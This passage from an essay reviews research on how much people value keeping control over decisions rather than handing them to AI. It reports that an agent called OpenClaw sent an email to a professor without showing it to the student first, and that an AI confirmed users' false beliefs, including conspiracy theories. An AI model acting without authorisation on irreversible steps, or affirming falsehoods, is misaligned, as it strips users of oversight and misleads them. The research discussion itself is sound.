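Economists have a method for doing this with other kinds of choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, wanted to know whether people who break the standard principles of rational choice do so on purpose. One such principle is transitivity: someone who prefers gamble A to B, and B to C, should prefer A to C. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly students:

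1. Participants saw six principles and decided, for each, whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. If a participant accepted transitivity and picked A over B and B over C, the rule would pick A over C on her behalf.
2. They made 33 choices between gambles that earlier studies had found likely to lead people to break the principles.
3. Whenever a participant had broken a principle she had accepted, the screen showed the principle beside her choices. She could change the choices, drop the principle, do both or leave everything as it was.

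Any of these decisions could determine what participants earned. In 468 conflicts between their choices and a principle, participants changed their choices to fit the principle in 47 percent and dropped the principle in 13 percent. They left the conflict in place in 37 percent, perhaps partly because they were getting tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards.

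The first stage is also relevant to control, because about 85 percent of participants let each principle choose for them. Nielsen and Rehbeck had considered this a high bar because people dislike having others choose for them. The principles worked from the participant's own preferences, so accepting one resembles handing a decision to an AI that would choose as the participant would. Saving effort cannot be the whole reason people accepted, because only 11 percent accepted deliberately absurd rules that would have saved them just as much.

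No published study appears to have applied this method to the control premium, though it would be fairly easy. In the experiment with shapes and algorithms, the algorithm was the better choice in 60 trials, but the average participant kept control in about 29 of them. An experimenter could first ask participants whether they accept the principle "let the algorithm decide whenever it would earn me more". After the trials, participants would see a list of the decisions they had kept against this principle and how much money they had lost by doing so, about 70 pence for the average participant. Those who then handed these decisions to the algorithm would be treating their control premium as a mistake, while those who dropped the principle would be standing by the premium.

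Nielsen and Rehbeck's design would need some changes, though, because it gave people a chance to revise only if they had accepted a principle and then broken it. The people who care most about control would probably reject the principle at the start, so they would never see what their decisions had cost.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, fixed a similar problem by letting everyone revisit all their choices. They also left out the absurd rules, which may have made the sensible ones look better, and used gambles where breaking a principle could spare people regret. They could clearly classify only some of the violations, and nearly 70 percent of those were intentional, meaning that people kept breaking the principle and did not endorse it in the end.

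Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a replication with 451 people. They found that people wanted to follow the principles, but saw violations as mistakes for only two of the six. They suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated ones. A participant who kept her decisions after seeing the cost might also have misunderstood that cost.

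People may also revise their choices to fit whatever rule the experimenter shows them. In an online version with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested a principle called independence and its absurd opposite. Participants who had accepted independence changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of conflicts, and those who had accepted the opposite revised towards it equally often. A study of control should therefore also offer the rival principle, "make my own decisions even if I earn somewhat less". If people moved towards whichever principle they saw, their revisions would be weak evidence of what they value.

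### Regret after handing over

People who regret handing over a decision may have discovered that they wanted control after all, or they may just dislike the result. *Assistant or Actor?*, the study of students new to AI agents, tried to separate these two explanations. Its 20 participants, all computer science students at one American university, used an agent called OpenClaw for five tasks. In one task, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor without showing it to the student first.

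All 20 students raised the lack of a preview or confirmation. Most thought the email was adequate or good, so *Assistant or Actor?* calls their reaction "delegation regret", meaning dissatisfaction with the agent for going beyond what the user would have authorised rather than for making an error. On a five-point scale, students rated their wish for the agent to ask first at 4.65 for the email but only 2.40 for checking which version of an assignment to submit, although the researchers considered the assignment task more serious. The agent did not submit the assignment, so students could still check its answer.

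Whether this was regret is less certain. The survey asked students what was most confusing or risky about each task, which invites complaints about risk. They also rated the email task as less successful than any other (3.70 out of 5, against at least 4.30 for the others), so the quality of the email may have bothered some of them. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have paused, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". That is an instrumental reason to want control, since checking the email could improve it. The study was also limited by its 20 students, fixed task order and made-up documents. It is better evidence that people want to approve irreversible actions than that they want control for its own sake.

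The analysis of conversations with Claude covers far more people but provides less information about each. Sharma and colleagues looked for exchanges in which users handed their judgement over to the AI, for example by asking it whether a partner was abusive or having it write all their romantic messages. Users tended to rate such exchanges highly, but ratings were well below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values. The researchers identified those cases partly by looking for regret, however, so the low ratings are not surprising.

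Signs of such actions appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the AI. The regretted messages often went to a partner, an ex or a relative and led to rejection or a worse argument. Some users also said they should have trusted their own intuition.

Neither study has a comparison group of people who kept control of their decisions. Some of those people presumably wish they had taken the AI's advice, and without knowing how many, we can't tell whether handing over a decision leads to more regret than keeping it.

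A lack of regret is not much reassurance either, because an arrangement can make someone content by affecting her ability to judge it. Sharma and colleagues also found users who had adopted false beliefs that the AI had confirmed, such as elaborate conspiracy theories. Most of them kept these beliefs, and the conversations had above-average ratings.

### Three readings of the control premium

The evidence is compatible with at least three views of what the premium is. If the woman asks an AI to take over all her financial decisions, the views differ on what her request means and what she will want afterwards.

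The first is that the premium expresses a considered value. A person can know exactly how much money they give up by deciding for themselves and still think it worthwhile, just as a hiker may walk up a mountain knowing there is a cable car. Some people paid to keep their own answer to a puzzle when the alternative was identical. The students who imagined deciding about a baby's treatment may have held on to the decision out of duty, and a list of the drawbacks would not remove that feeling. On this view, the woman asks the AI to take over because its advantage is now worth more to her than control, but she still loses something. She would want to be able to take decisions back, and would mind if the AI started making ones she had not mentioned.

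The second view is that the premium is a costly bias. *The intrinsic value of choice* suggests that people may treat choosing as valuable because they usually know best what suits them, and then keep doing so even when it makes them worse off. The cost is also easy to overlook. If the woman would never pay $40,000 outright for the right to pick a fund, she should question giving up the same amount in lower returns. The results of Dykstra and colleagues also support this view, since a few seconds of extra thought should not so easily override a deep value. On this view, the woman's request to the AI corrects her bias, and if she later feels an urge to interfere, a reminder of the cost should be enough to stop her.

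The third view is that the premium is a habit that will fade as AI proves reliable. People learned to like control when giving it up was often a bad idea. Experienced users of coding agents approve fewer actions one by one, and Anthropic's staff intervened less as the agent got better at hard tasks. People may not miss what they give up. Sharma and colleagues do not count it as a loss of power when someone loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains GPS. On this view, the woman's request shows that she has come to trust the AI because of its record. She should interfere less each year without any reminders, though a serious failure might revive her wish for control.

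| | Considered value | Costly bias | Fading habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees what her last intervention cost | She may think it was worth it | She wishes she had not intervened | She changes little until she has seen the AI do well |
| The AI does well for a year | She still wants to be able to take decisions back | She wants this only if she forgets the cost | She rarely thinks about it |
| The AI offers a decision back at no cost | She takes it | She may take it, since it is free | She increasingly declines |

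The column that fits could vary from person to person, and from decision to decision for the same person. The woman might be glad never to choose another electricity tariff but still insist on deciding when to retire.

The third view is mainly a prediction about behaviour, and it could come true without settling what people would endorse. The woman's wish for control might fade because she has seen that she doesn't need it, or because she no longer understands her finances well enough to use it. At the outset, she could have welcomed the first change and dreaded the second, though both would look the same in a record of how often she intervenes.

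### From single choices to lasting handovers

Participants in the experiments gave up one small decision at a time and still controlled almost everything else in their lives, so their premiums may be a poor guide to what people would pay to avoid handing over many decisions for good. Suppose the woman will make 1,000 financial decisions over the next ten years and would give up $5 to keep any one of them, for a total of $5,000. She might give up $50,000 to avoid having no say in her finances at all. But she might also give up less than $5,000 if she would be satisfied with keeping the ten decisions she cares about most, just as many participants were satisfied with being able to adjust forecasts slightly.

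Adding up small premiums would be safer if she could always take the decisions back. An experiment ends after an hour, but in a lasting handover she can lose the knowledge she would need to resume control. *Behavioural feasible set* draws on economic work on incomplete contracts to explain why this matters to organisations. Nobody can specify in advance what an agent should do in every situation, so it matters a great deal who has the right to decide when something unforeseen happens. Qualities such as prudence and fairness are also hard to measure, so it is hard to write them into a contract or notice when they decline. The woman might therefore refuse a permanent handover for purely instrumental reasons, even if she would show no premium for control in an experiment.

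The other large difference is the ability of whoever would take over. In most of the experiments that measured how much money people would give up to keep control, the alternative was another participant or a simple program. A capable AI could offer much more. If an AI would leave the woman with $600,000, she would let it take over even though she values control as much as before, because that is well above the $467,000 she would require with a premium of 16.7 percent.

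If more people hand decisions to AI as it improves, that will not show that the preference for control was a bias or that it has faded. Researchers would need to check whether the point of indifference has moved. If the woman would accept $420,000 next year instead of $467,000, control has become less important to her. If she still requires $467,000, her preference is the same, even if a better offer leads her to give up control.

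Lasting handovers also make the fourth test harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues argue that ceding judgement can compound, because someone who acts on judgements that are not her own may end up in circumstances that suit those judgements better than her values. They compare this to people who lose themselves in a relationship for decades. If the woman says after ten years that she is glad the AI took over, she may be right. But the AI will have influenced where she lives, when she retired and what she considers a good result, so her approval comes partly from the arrangement she is judging.

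Researchers could reduce this problem by recording what people want before the handover and giving control back at intervals. For example, volunteers could write down which financial decisions matter to them and why. They would then spend six months making those decisions with an AI's advice and six months leaving them to the AI, in random order. They would also see what each period had cost them. A year later, they would reread their statement and say which arrangement they would choose. Six months is still short, and volunteers might be unusually comfortable with AI, but the trial would cover all four tests.
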